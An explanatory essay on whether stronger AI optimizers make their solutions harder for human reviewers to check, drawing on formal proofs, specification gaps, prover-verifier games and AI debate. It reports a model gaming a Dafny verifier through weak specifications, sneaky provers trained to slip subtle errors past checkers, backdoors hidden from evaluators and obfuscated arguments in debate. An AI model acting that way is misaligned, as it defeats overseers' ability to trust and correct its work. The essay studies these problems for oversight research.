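# Whether Stronger Optimizers Make Their Solutions Costlier to Review

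## The argument that human review catches what a specification misses

A formal specification states what a solution must satisfy, in a language precise enough for a machine to check the solution against it. Programmers write specifications for software. In mathematics, the specification is the statement of a theorem, and the solution is a proof of it. People who write specifications try to include everything they want but often leave something out. A solution can then meet the specification without doing what they wanted, which is an unintended satisfaction.

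One argument is that omissions from a specification do little harm, because a person who reviews the solution will notice them. Whether the person notices depends on where the solution came from. An optimizer is any process that searches for solutions satisfying a specification, such as a student with a problem sheet or an AI system in training. One optimizer is stronger than another if it finds solutions that the other misses. The question is whether people still notice omissions when the optimizer is strong. This matters for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals to let an AI's output take effect only with a checked guarantee that it meets a safety specification.

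### Two specifications with gaps

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns the empty list for every input satisfies it, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. The Lean course notes *Week 9* rule this out by also requiring the output to contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times. A quicksort *Case Study* in the documentation of F-star, a language for verified programs, deliberately uses a weaker second condition, that input and output have the same members, which allows a program to turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Anyone who sees an empty list knows that something is wrong, but a long sorted list with one duplicate missing looks fine.

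*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write specifications, gives exact terms for this. R_F is the set of input-output pairs that the formal specification accepts, and R_I is the set that people meant it to accept. The specification is sound if R_F ⊆ R_I and complete if R_I ⊆ R_F. Unintended satisfactions are the pairs in R_F but not in R_I, such as the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output. A machine can test whether a pair belongs to R_F, but the defense needs a person to judge whether it belongs to R_I, because nobody has written R_I down in a formal language.

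Lean is a language for machine-checked proofs. A Lean proof includes every step, even those that a paper for human readers would skip, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts have vetted. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

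In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all a, b, c and n in ℕ with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, and at first glance it looks like Fermat's theorem. But ℕ includes zero in Lean, so the statement is false, because both sides are 0 when a, b and c are 0 and n is 3. Lean's kernel will reject any attempted proof, but an optimizer that is free to prove or disprove the statement can return those four numbers as a disproof. A mathematician who reads them will see at once that the error is in the Lean statement and that Fermat's theorem is unaffected.

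### The premises of the cheap-review defense

The cheap-review defense generalizes from cases like these. It holds that incomplete specifications are tolerable because people spot unintended solutions quickly. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Gaps in a specification show up in solutions. A gap that no solution exploits does no harm, and a solution that exploits one carries the evidence.
2. A person reads the solutions.
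3. Unintended solutions look wrong to that person, often because they are suspiciously short.
4. Reading a solution costs far less than finding it, so people can afford to read, repair the specification and search again.

Google DeepMind runs something close to this procedure. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes its collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and a person inspects any result on an open problem. These inspections mostly reveal mistakes in the statements. Contributors have fixed 291 mistakes found in this and other ways. About a third came from subtleties in how Lean represents things, such as its inclusion of zero in ℕ, and nearly half came from mistranslating the source, for instance by omitting a hypothesis. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial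 to be odd, including those above its degree, which are all zero, so no polynomial could satisfy it. Conditions here favor human review because each problem has an informal version beside the formal one, the reviewers know both Lean and the subject, and solutions to open problems are still rare enough to inspect by hand.

Tan (2026) describes a real counterpart of the empty list in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a language model to complete programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. The model earned full reward when its program verified, partial credit when the program only compiled, and nothing for altering the specification or switching the verifier off. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then inspected the logged outputs for five of those problems and found that many of the verified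 programs had very short bodies. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. Another contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called the helper. Inspecting five problems was enough to expose these shortcuts after a run that had used roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier.

This result supports the argument for human review, but the model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and the gaps it found were easy to see. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes generative AI as "unusually good at finding the gap" between a measure and the thing it measures, and there is reason to expect the remaining gaps to be harder to see. Reviewers fix the gaps they notice, so the ones left in a specification are those they have missed. For example, a specification that has been fixed to reject an empty list may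 still accept a list with a duplicate dropped. A weak optimizer may find none of the remaining gaps, but a stronger one searches further and is more likely to find them.

Stronger optimizers most threaten the premise that unintended solutions look wrong. An audit of 100 statements from the DeepMind collection gives a small indication of how often a short proof would reveal a gap in the specification. Of the 14 statements found to be unfaithful, seven had minor shifts that left a valid problem at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three weakened the intended claim, which is the dangerous kind of error. *Formal Conjectures* reports that at most two were open to a trivial shortcut, so at least one of the three weakened statements would have needed a proof of some substance, whose length would not have alerted a reader.

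Shortness can also lead a reviewer to reject a correct solution. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI system Claude Fable. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample was a single explicit map in three variables. A reviewer who took a short answer to a famous problem as a sign of a loophole would have rejected it. As optimizers get stronger, a larger share of their surprising solutions will be correct, so surprise will be weaker evidence of a mistake.

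Stronger optimizers also weaken the assumption that reading a solution takes much less work than finding one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2026 that a team of Claude agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long. A person reading eight hours a day at one line a second, which is too fast to follow a proof, would need about 450 days to read it.

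Whether anyone reads the solutions at all depends more on volume and habit than on the strength of any one optimizer. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the human safeguard disappears when developers accept AI-written code with little or no review. In mathematics, the readers are willing but short of time. Tao reported that nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions were awaiting assessment on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Previously, at most one or two had been waiting at a time.

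The premise that gaps in a specification show up in solutions is the strongest of the four, at least for proofs and programs, where the whole solution is written out. But it means only that the evidence is somewhere in the text, which is little assurance when the text is 13 million lines long.

### Checking, understanding and judging the specification

A glance at a solution is always quick, so claiming that review is quick means little without stating how good the review must be. The miss rate is the share of unintended solutions that reviewers accept. Review cost is the skilled human time needed to bring the miss rate down to a chosen level. Reviewers must divide that time among three jobs that arguments about review often conflate: checking that a solution meets the specification, understanding the solution, and judging whether the specification captures what its authors meant.

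Machines have taken over the job of checking proofs. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, and a reviewer exposed a serious gap in an earlier version only two months into the effort. Lean checked the 13-million-line version, so no person had to follow the argument. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and according to Xena, compiling the code took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Jacobian counterexample was checked even faster. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and note that Lean verifications appeared on the day of the announcement. Checkers can also have faults. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a bug, since patched, let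 Lean accept a bogus proof. But a fault of that kind can be repaired once for every proof that relies on the checker.

Understanding has not kept pace with verification. The relevant property is legibility, or how easily a competent person can follow a solution and judge whether it does what its authors wanted. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the Jacobian counterexample before anyone could explain its coefficients. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later explained in *Jacobian Conjecture* which monomials appear in it, but they left the coefficients as an open problem.

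Formal proofs are especially hard to read. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) reports results that an AI prover formalized in Lean and that the human authors then rewrote for human readers, which was difficult because Lean code is written for a type-checker. AI-written prose can be hard to read for other reasons. *Even more on AI and math* describes a researcher's struggle with an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems. The proof seemed well written on the surface, but it offered little intuition, introduced a lot of new notation, and continued where most mathematicians would have stopped to look for something simpler. Tao adds that polish can itself make a proof harder to follow. Human authors tend to leave traces of effort at the difficult steps, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show a reader where to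 slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy removes these traces, so a reviewer has less help finding an exploited gap.

A machine check does not assess the specification, so judging it is a separate job. In a specification audit, a person reads the specification, with every definition it depends on, and judges whether it matches what its authors meant. Output review means reading the solution itself. The audit was easy for the Fermat proof. Humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic, and a comparison program confirmed that it matched Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Other statements depend on thousands of lines of unvetted definitions.

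Even a short formal statement needs a person to check that it matches the intended theorem. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 with accompanying Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, by the count on Xena. OpenAI never claimed that all of the code did, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily assume so. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an AI system spent eight days formalizing nearly a whole algebra paper. A comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses that the system had not derived from the paper's assumptions. Such a proof can look normal in length and style, because the fault is in the statement it proves.

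As formal proofs become easier to check, the work of understanding them and judging their specifications can grow, partly as a result. When machines can easily write and check proofs, people get more proofs, longer proofs, and more statements that no person wrote. Someone then has to understand each one and judge its specification.

The Fermat misstatement also makes the defense look stronger than it is, because the misstatement is false, and the failure of any attempt to prove it serves as a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, describes three wrong statements that got through repeated rounds of an AI agent's own checks. The agent kept reporting that it could not finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples and saw that the statements themselves were wrong. If a statement is instead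 true but weaker than intended, there is no such warning, because the proof succeeds and the kernel accepts it. *AI4SLT* ranks a successful proof of the wrong statement as the most dangerous failure in the project, and recommends that a person review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

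## The view that review costs rise

On this view, reviewers must spend more skilled time on each solution as optimizers get stronger to keep the miss rate the same. There are four main reasons to expect this. An optimizer selected for passing a check is under no pressure to produce readable solutions. Stronger search reaches methods that reviewers have never seen, and it finds deeper gaps to exploit. Finally, some short statements have only very long proofs.

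### No reward for being readable

A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid. It accepts both a one-page proof that a student could follow and a thousand pages of case analysis, so an optimizer selected only for passing the checker will return whichever its search finds first. Few valid proofs are readable, because a proof stays valid when someone adds detours, repetitions and unused lemmas, and few of these additions make it clearer.

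The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), argues that people can prove hard theorems only by building concepts as they go, so a proof has to make sense at least to its author. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on First Proof, a set of ten research questions that eleven mathematicians released in February 2026 as a test for AI. Litt thought that AI systems had between them solved six to eight of the ten, but that many of the correct solutions were so poorly written that they were very hard to check. OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were right. Litt also said that the human authors often developed useful terminology along the way, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

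Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, describes one way that solutions become harder to review. A definition lets an author write out a repeated pattern once and refer to it by name afterwards. A prover that introduces no definitions has to write the pattern out every time. For example, a 40-line pattern that occurs 50 times would take 2,000 lines, while a definition and 50 one-line references would take 90. The reader of the long version also has to notice that the 50 passages are the same.

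### Methods the reviewer has never met

A reviewer who knows a method can skim the routine steps and slow down where the method tends to fail. If the method is new to them, they have to learn it first, which can take far longer than reading the solution.

Bessis estimates that a professional mathematician has read a few hundred articles out of millions, less than 0.1% of the literature, whereas a language model can train on all of it. Many of a model's findings may therefore come from connecting fields that no single reader knows. Bessis's best idea, a construction called divided Garside categories, made it possible to prove a classical conjecture. It was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in algebraic K-theory, another branch of mathematics. Bessis thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance early on. A reviewer of a proof built on that link would need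 to know both fields or trust someone else about one of them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much more extreme case. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper for human readers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. It also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No individual reviewer knows all of that well. A team could divide the work, but someone would still have to check that the parts fit together.

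### Exploits that look like work

The two previous arguments apply equally to correct and unintended solutions. The argument about deep exploits does more damage to the case that review takes little effort, because it concerns the cues reviewers use to tell correct solutions from unintended ones.

A weak optimizer finds only the gaps that take little search, and the results tend to be short and odd, like the Dafny program that returned 0. A strong one can also find gaps that take a long construction to exploit, and the solution is then as long and difficult as an intended one. Mathematicians who review a proof look for a step that doesn't follow, but in an unintended satisfaction every step follows. The reviewer has to notice that one of those valid steps relies on something that whoever wrote the specification never meant to allow.

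Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, gives an idea of what a deep gap looks like, though nobody set out to exploit it. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%. Flyspeck's argument bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report a criticism from 2017 that the constant c depends on the packing, when the intended statement has a single c for all packings. The difference is the order of two quantifiers:

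- Intended: there is a c such that, for every packing, the bound holds.
- Proved: for every packing, there is a c such that the bound holds.

The weaker version loses little. The upper bound on each packing's density still falls to π/√18 as the ball grows, but there is no limit on how slowly it falls that holds for all packings. Flyspeck was a careful project that did a great deal of real mathematics, and neither the length nor the seriousness of its proof would have led a reader to suspect the quantifiers.

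Kallel and El Louadi think that some gaps can't be found even by reading the whole statement carefully. Their example is OpenAI's August 2026 counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critic objected that the groups in the counterexample lack a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal statement does require this property, with the standard definition, but concluded that an auditor would also have to examine the construction. That conclusion is too strong, because if the statement requires the property and defines it correctly, a proof that the kernel accepts establishes that the groups have it, however strange the construction looks. Any remaining doubt is about the statement's other definitions. The definition of a condition called property (T), for example, covers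 only a restricted range of cases, and a specialist would have to judge whether the restriction matters.

### No computable limit on proof length

Results in logic show that a short statement does not always have a reasonably short proof, so a reviewer cannot always expect one.

Take a formal theory in which a machine can check proofs. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem with a statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Then anyone could find out whether a given statement S is a theorem, as follows:

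1. Count the symbols in S to get n, and compute f(n).
2. List every string of at most f(n) symbols. The list is long but finite.
3. Run the checker on each string. If one of them is a proof of S, then S is a theorem. If none is, S is not a theorem.

This procedure always stops with the right answer, so theoremhood in the theory would be decidable. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure decides theoremhood in a consistent theory rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic, so there is no such f. Some weaker theories are decidable, so the argument does not apply to them. *The Mathematician at the Wall* gives two examples, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition only and Tarski's theory of real closed fields.

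It follows that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of length n has no proof shorter than f(n). There must be infinitely many such theorems, since a finite number of exceptions could be stored in a table and used to correct f into a computable bound that holds for every theorem. The only assumption about proofs is that a machine can check them. Better notation, a larger library of definitions or extra axioms may shorten particular proofs, but the same argument applies to the improved system.

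Proofs reach practical limits much sooner. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) cites the computer scientist Albert Meyer's result that a machine able to decide the truth of formulas from one simple class, each at most a thousand bits long, would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. Meyer's result concerns machine size rather than proof length, but the paper takes it to show that simple statements can have impossibly long formal proofs.

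When a theorem's shortest proof is very long, a weak optimizer returns nothing to review, but a stronger one may return a proof that no amount of rewriting can make short. This is a worst case, and the theorems people care about may not be among those with only long proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a 13-million-line Lean proof, but Wiles's proof takes 129 pages.

### More search can also find shorter solutions

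Suppose a stronger optimizer can find every solution a weaker one can, and others too. For any fixed specification, the shortest solution it can find is then no longer than the shortest the weaker one can find. Reviewers would have more to read only if the stronger optimizer returned a solution longer than the shortest it could find. But a stronger optimizer can also solve more problems, and the newly solvable ones will often have long solutions. The average solution can therefore get longer even while the solutions to each particular problem get shorter.

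AI proofs are sometimes much longer than they need to be. The researcher in *Even more on AI and math* who struggled with an AI proof of their own open problem eventually decided it would be easier to prove the result themselves. The AI proof took more than seven pages, while the researcher's took two and proved something slightly stronger. Knowing the answer in advance helped, but the work still put the researcher behind on other things. Shortening was quick in another case, recounted by Kallel and El Louadi. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and five mathematicians published a short version of the proof the same day, having verified it themselves.

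The argument from readability is about what people select for. Letovsky suggests searching for shorter equivalents of a proof through transformations that preserve what it proves, and a stronger optimizer should be better at this search. Shorter solutions aren't necessarily safer, though, because when a specification has an obvious gap, the shortest solution often exploits it. Reviewers tend to catch that kind of exploit, so selecting for brevity at least tends to make failures easier to spot.

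Optimizer strength also complicates the argument about deep exploits. An optimizer returns whatever is easiest to find, and for a strong one that will often be the intended solution rather than a deep exploit. Unintended solutions might then become rarer. Those that remain would occur mostly on very hard or impossible tasks, such as open research problems, where reviewers have the least idea what a correct solution should look like. The miss rate counts only unintended solutions, so it could rise even as their number fell.

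### Proofs that no one understands

The best-known opponents of machine-checked proof base their case less on optimizers than on the limits of human attention. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues argued against program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software meets its specification. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and others restate, generalize and use the result, finding mistakes along the way. This process can be slow. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verifications of programs never go through this process, because they are long, shallow and dull and nobody will read them. They also pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal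 specification has to be informal, so no proof can cover it.

Parts of the paper have not held up. It predicted that no verifier would ever return the message "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, because anything so complex is bound to be imperfect. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote a *Letter to the Editor* in reply, and in a note on that letter he credits the paper with excellent observations but says it drew the wrong conclusions about program verification. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) similarly concludes that the paper was right about acceptance being social but wrong about where the social process would lead.

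Two of the three returned to the subject after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution" and attack machine-checked proof on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton's argument about specification bears on the defense that review takes little work. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside gives 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took about another century to find one. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems that write their own definitions to make subtler mistakes of this sort, and so to produce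 flawless proofs of the wrong problem. They say that mathematicians are already spending days on the definitions in OpenAI's manuscripts before they can turn to the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is real work for reviewers, but it comes from new definitions and would arise with a weak optimizer too. A stronger optimizer adds to it mainly because it can attempt problems that need more new definitions.

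A proof checker must itself be checked, which creates a regress. Someone who trusts a Lean proof also trusts the kernel, the compiler that built it, and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton describe a run of bugs that AI tools exposed in Lean in the summer of 2026. The kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker called Nanoda also missed the error. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one false lemma in a shared library would let a machine prove any statement. Stronger optimizers make this problem worse because a kernel bug gives them another way to pass the check.

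It is also the most fixable of the three problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's 17 million lines within a day of their release. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, so the worry about specification is also answered for this theorem. DeMillo and Lipton's claim that for truly interesting theorems formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" is no longer tenable.

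In their argument about utility, they assume a perfect specification and a flawless checker, and question what use a proof is if nobody can read it. In their view, a machine-checked proof conveys only whether the result is verified, and gives a graduate student no technique to use on another problem. Bessis, who has a similar worry, imagined earlier in 2026 that an AI company had produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis two million lines long, a figure that turned out to be too low by a factor of more than eight. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand, such as Mathlib, and a layer of "Mathslop", results known to be correct but whose proofs no human has ever understood. An early example was the startup Math Inc's 200,000-line formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It offered no clean definitions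 for others to build on, and it angered the Mathlib community. Bessis allows that future AI systems may learn to supply such definitions themselves.

Losing insight is a different harm from accepting an unintended solution. The argument about utility assumes that there is no unintended solution, and Bessis says outright that the trouble with unintelligible mathematics isn't that it might be false. A company that wants a verified program, or an engineer who needs to know whether an equation has a solution, may not mind if the proof teaches them nothing, and neither complaint gives them a reason to distrust the result.

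Bessis observes that published proofs by humans are full of missed errors, but that these tend to be contained and fixable because the mathematicians understood what they were trying to show. The same understanding helps catch a bad specification, since a mathematician who noticed that a theorem was true only because of a slip in its statement would normally say so. The person solving the problem is therefore the first to review its statement, whereas an optimizer selected only for passing a check does no such review.

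Lost insight can also make review harder later, because fewer people will be able to do it. The researcher who replaced seven pages with two doubts they could have done so without spending a lot of time earlier in life proving related results. They wonder whether they would have put in that time if they could have pressed a button and waited an hour for the answer.

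## The view that review stays affordable

On this view, people can keep reviewing solutions with reasonable effort even when very strong optimizers produce them. Its supporters argue that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it. They also expect AI systems to reduce reviewers' work by writing solutions that are easier to check and by finding flaws in each other's solutions.

### Checking is easier than finding

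Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with Claude agents, factored an 896-bit challenge number, about 270 digits long, in September 2026. Someone who knows nothing about factoring can check the answer by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result with the challenge number, and a stronger optimizer wouldn't make that any harder. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors are practically impossible to find but take a split second to check.

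NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fast procedure can check. For example, if the question is whether N has a factor between 2 and k, such a factor is a certificate. In symbols, the answer for an input x is yes exactly when there is some certificate w that the checking procedure V(x, w) accepts, where V is fast and the length of w is at most a fixed power of the length of x. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast procedure can answer without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

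Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) applies the principle well beyond mathematics. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most of the research on making AI safe while people concentrated on evaluating that research. The essay points out that people can tell who is winning a game they could never play well and can compare smartphones they could never build. It also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers, though a paper there takes about 12 hours to review and perhaps 1,000 to write.

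That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement is also a poor measure of how many flaws reviewers miss, since both committees can overlook the same one. And even if reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing one, the total review time can still grow too large. If reviewing a paper takes an eightieth of the time that writing one used to take, and machines write a thousand times as many papers, reviewers need more than twelve times the hours that people used to spend writing.

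Leike himself lists exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in the pills without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. A signature is easier to write than to authenticate. Evaluation is also harder when someone has built the thing to deceive the evaluator. For example, an AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike adds that if reviewers can't run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

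### No short certificate for harmlessness

A reviewer can fully check a factorization with one multiplication because the specification covers everything anyone wants. When a specification is incomplete, a person still has to judge whether a solution that meets it also does something unwanted.

The claim that a solution has no unwanted effect covers every input and every circumstance. A single bad input is a certificate that the solution is flawed, but there is in general no comparably short certificate that it is fine. Complexity theorists put questions whose "no" answers have short certificates in the class coNP, which most of them believe differs from NP. The situation is worse for programs, because Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In *Program Analysis is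 Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make precise the popular belief that finding true statements about programs is harder than checking proposed ones, but they also prove a version of Rice's theorem that applies to both tasks.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Wentworth argues that people get the intuition that checking is easier from problems in NP, where checking a solution is easy by definition. Everyday experience has a similar bias, because people tend to outsource tasks whose results they can check. Reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Wentworth suggests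 that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried a death sentence.

One commenter on the post argued that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one whose halting depends on an open question in logic, can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter would have the author attach a proof, and reject any proof that takes too long to check. Similarly, most websites don't let users post arbitrary HTML, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format such as Markdown instead.

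Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for programs that seem obviously fine and aren't. The first commenter expected such tricks to be easy to recognize once someone pointed them out. The commenter cited the underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and said laypeople can recognize the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that are hard to recognize. A third participant added that fixing each flaw an AI system points out never establishes that none are left.

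Reviewers can limit their effort by sending back whatever is unclear, but they then also reject correct solutions, including every proof of a theorem whose shortest proof is too long to read. How much is lost this way depends on how much ability an optimizer loses when it has to be clear. Against an adversary, the policy also needs a challenger able to find the trick in a solution. Experiments have begun to measure both the loss of ability and how well challengers find such tricks.

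### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a language model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The solutions got longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging less optimized ones. This is direct evidence that optimizing only to pass a check makes solutions harder to read, even when the problems are easy.

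To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices in one of two roles, assigned at random. A helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. A sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince it.

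The sneaky prover's successes go into the verifier's next training set, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another. The game is designed to achieve completeness, meaning that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, who again had 45 seconds to judge each solution in a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones. People's accuracy and speed both improved over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. But the prover gained only about half as much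 accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

The sneaky prover also improved, moving from solutions full of obvious mistakes to mostly sound ones with a single flaw. In one, Tom and Jerry need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each of them owes $75, not $100. In a pilot with ten people, the share of sneaky solutions they judged correctly fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot's design was flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order and may have learned or tired. Still, the result suggests that the same training can lower the miss rate for honest mistakes while raising it for deliberate ones.

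The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into filler. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. But if the pattern is real, a very strong optimizer might need a series of verifiers between itself and a human reader.

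A harder limitation is that every problem in the experiment had a known answer, which determined whether a solution was labeled correct. A specification with an unnoticed gap has no such labels. If the labels came from the specification itself, they would mark unintended solutions as correct, and the helpful prover would earn reward for presenting those solutions convincingly.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution to make it readable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a pair from small open models, again for grade-school math. Their solver reached 57.0% accuracy on its own and 56.9% with a translator rewriting its solutions, while a single model trained in the older way reached 22.3%. This method also needs known answers,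 because the translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they did not test them on people. They also count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's, even if the reasoning is entirely different. The translations met this standard 99.8% of the time.

### Debate between AI systems

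A second AI system can also help reviewers by looking for flaws. The sorted list with one duplicate missing looks fine to a person, but the second system can point out that the input contains the number 2 twice and the output only once, which anyone can confirm in seconds. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with an unreliable language model did much better than the model alone or people working unaided.

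In debate, two AI systems argue about a solution in front of a human judge, and each earns reward for winning. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. The judge then has to check only a version number, not the rest of the code.

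Each exchange in a debate narrows the disputed claim, so the judge's work can stay small even when the solution is enormous, provided the critic can find the flaw. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent knows one must be false but can't tell which. This difficulty, called the obfuscated arguments problem, arose in experiments reported in 2020 without anyone designing it. An unintended solution of several million lines could create the same difficulty for a critic about as strong as the optimizer.

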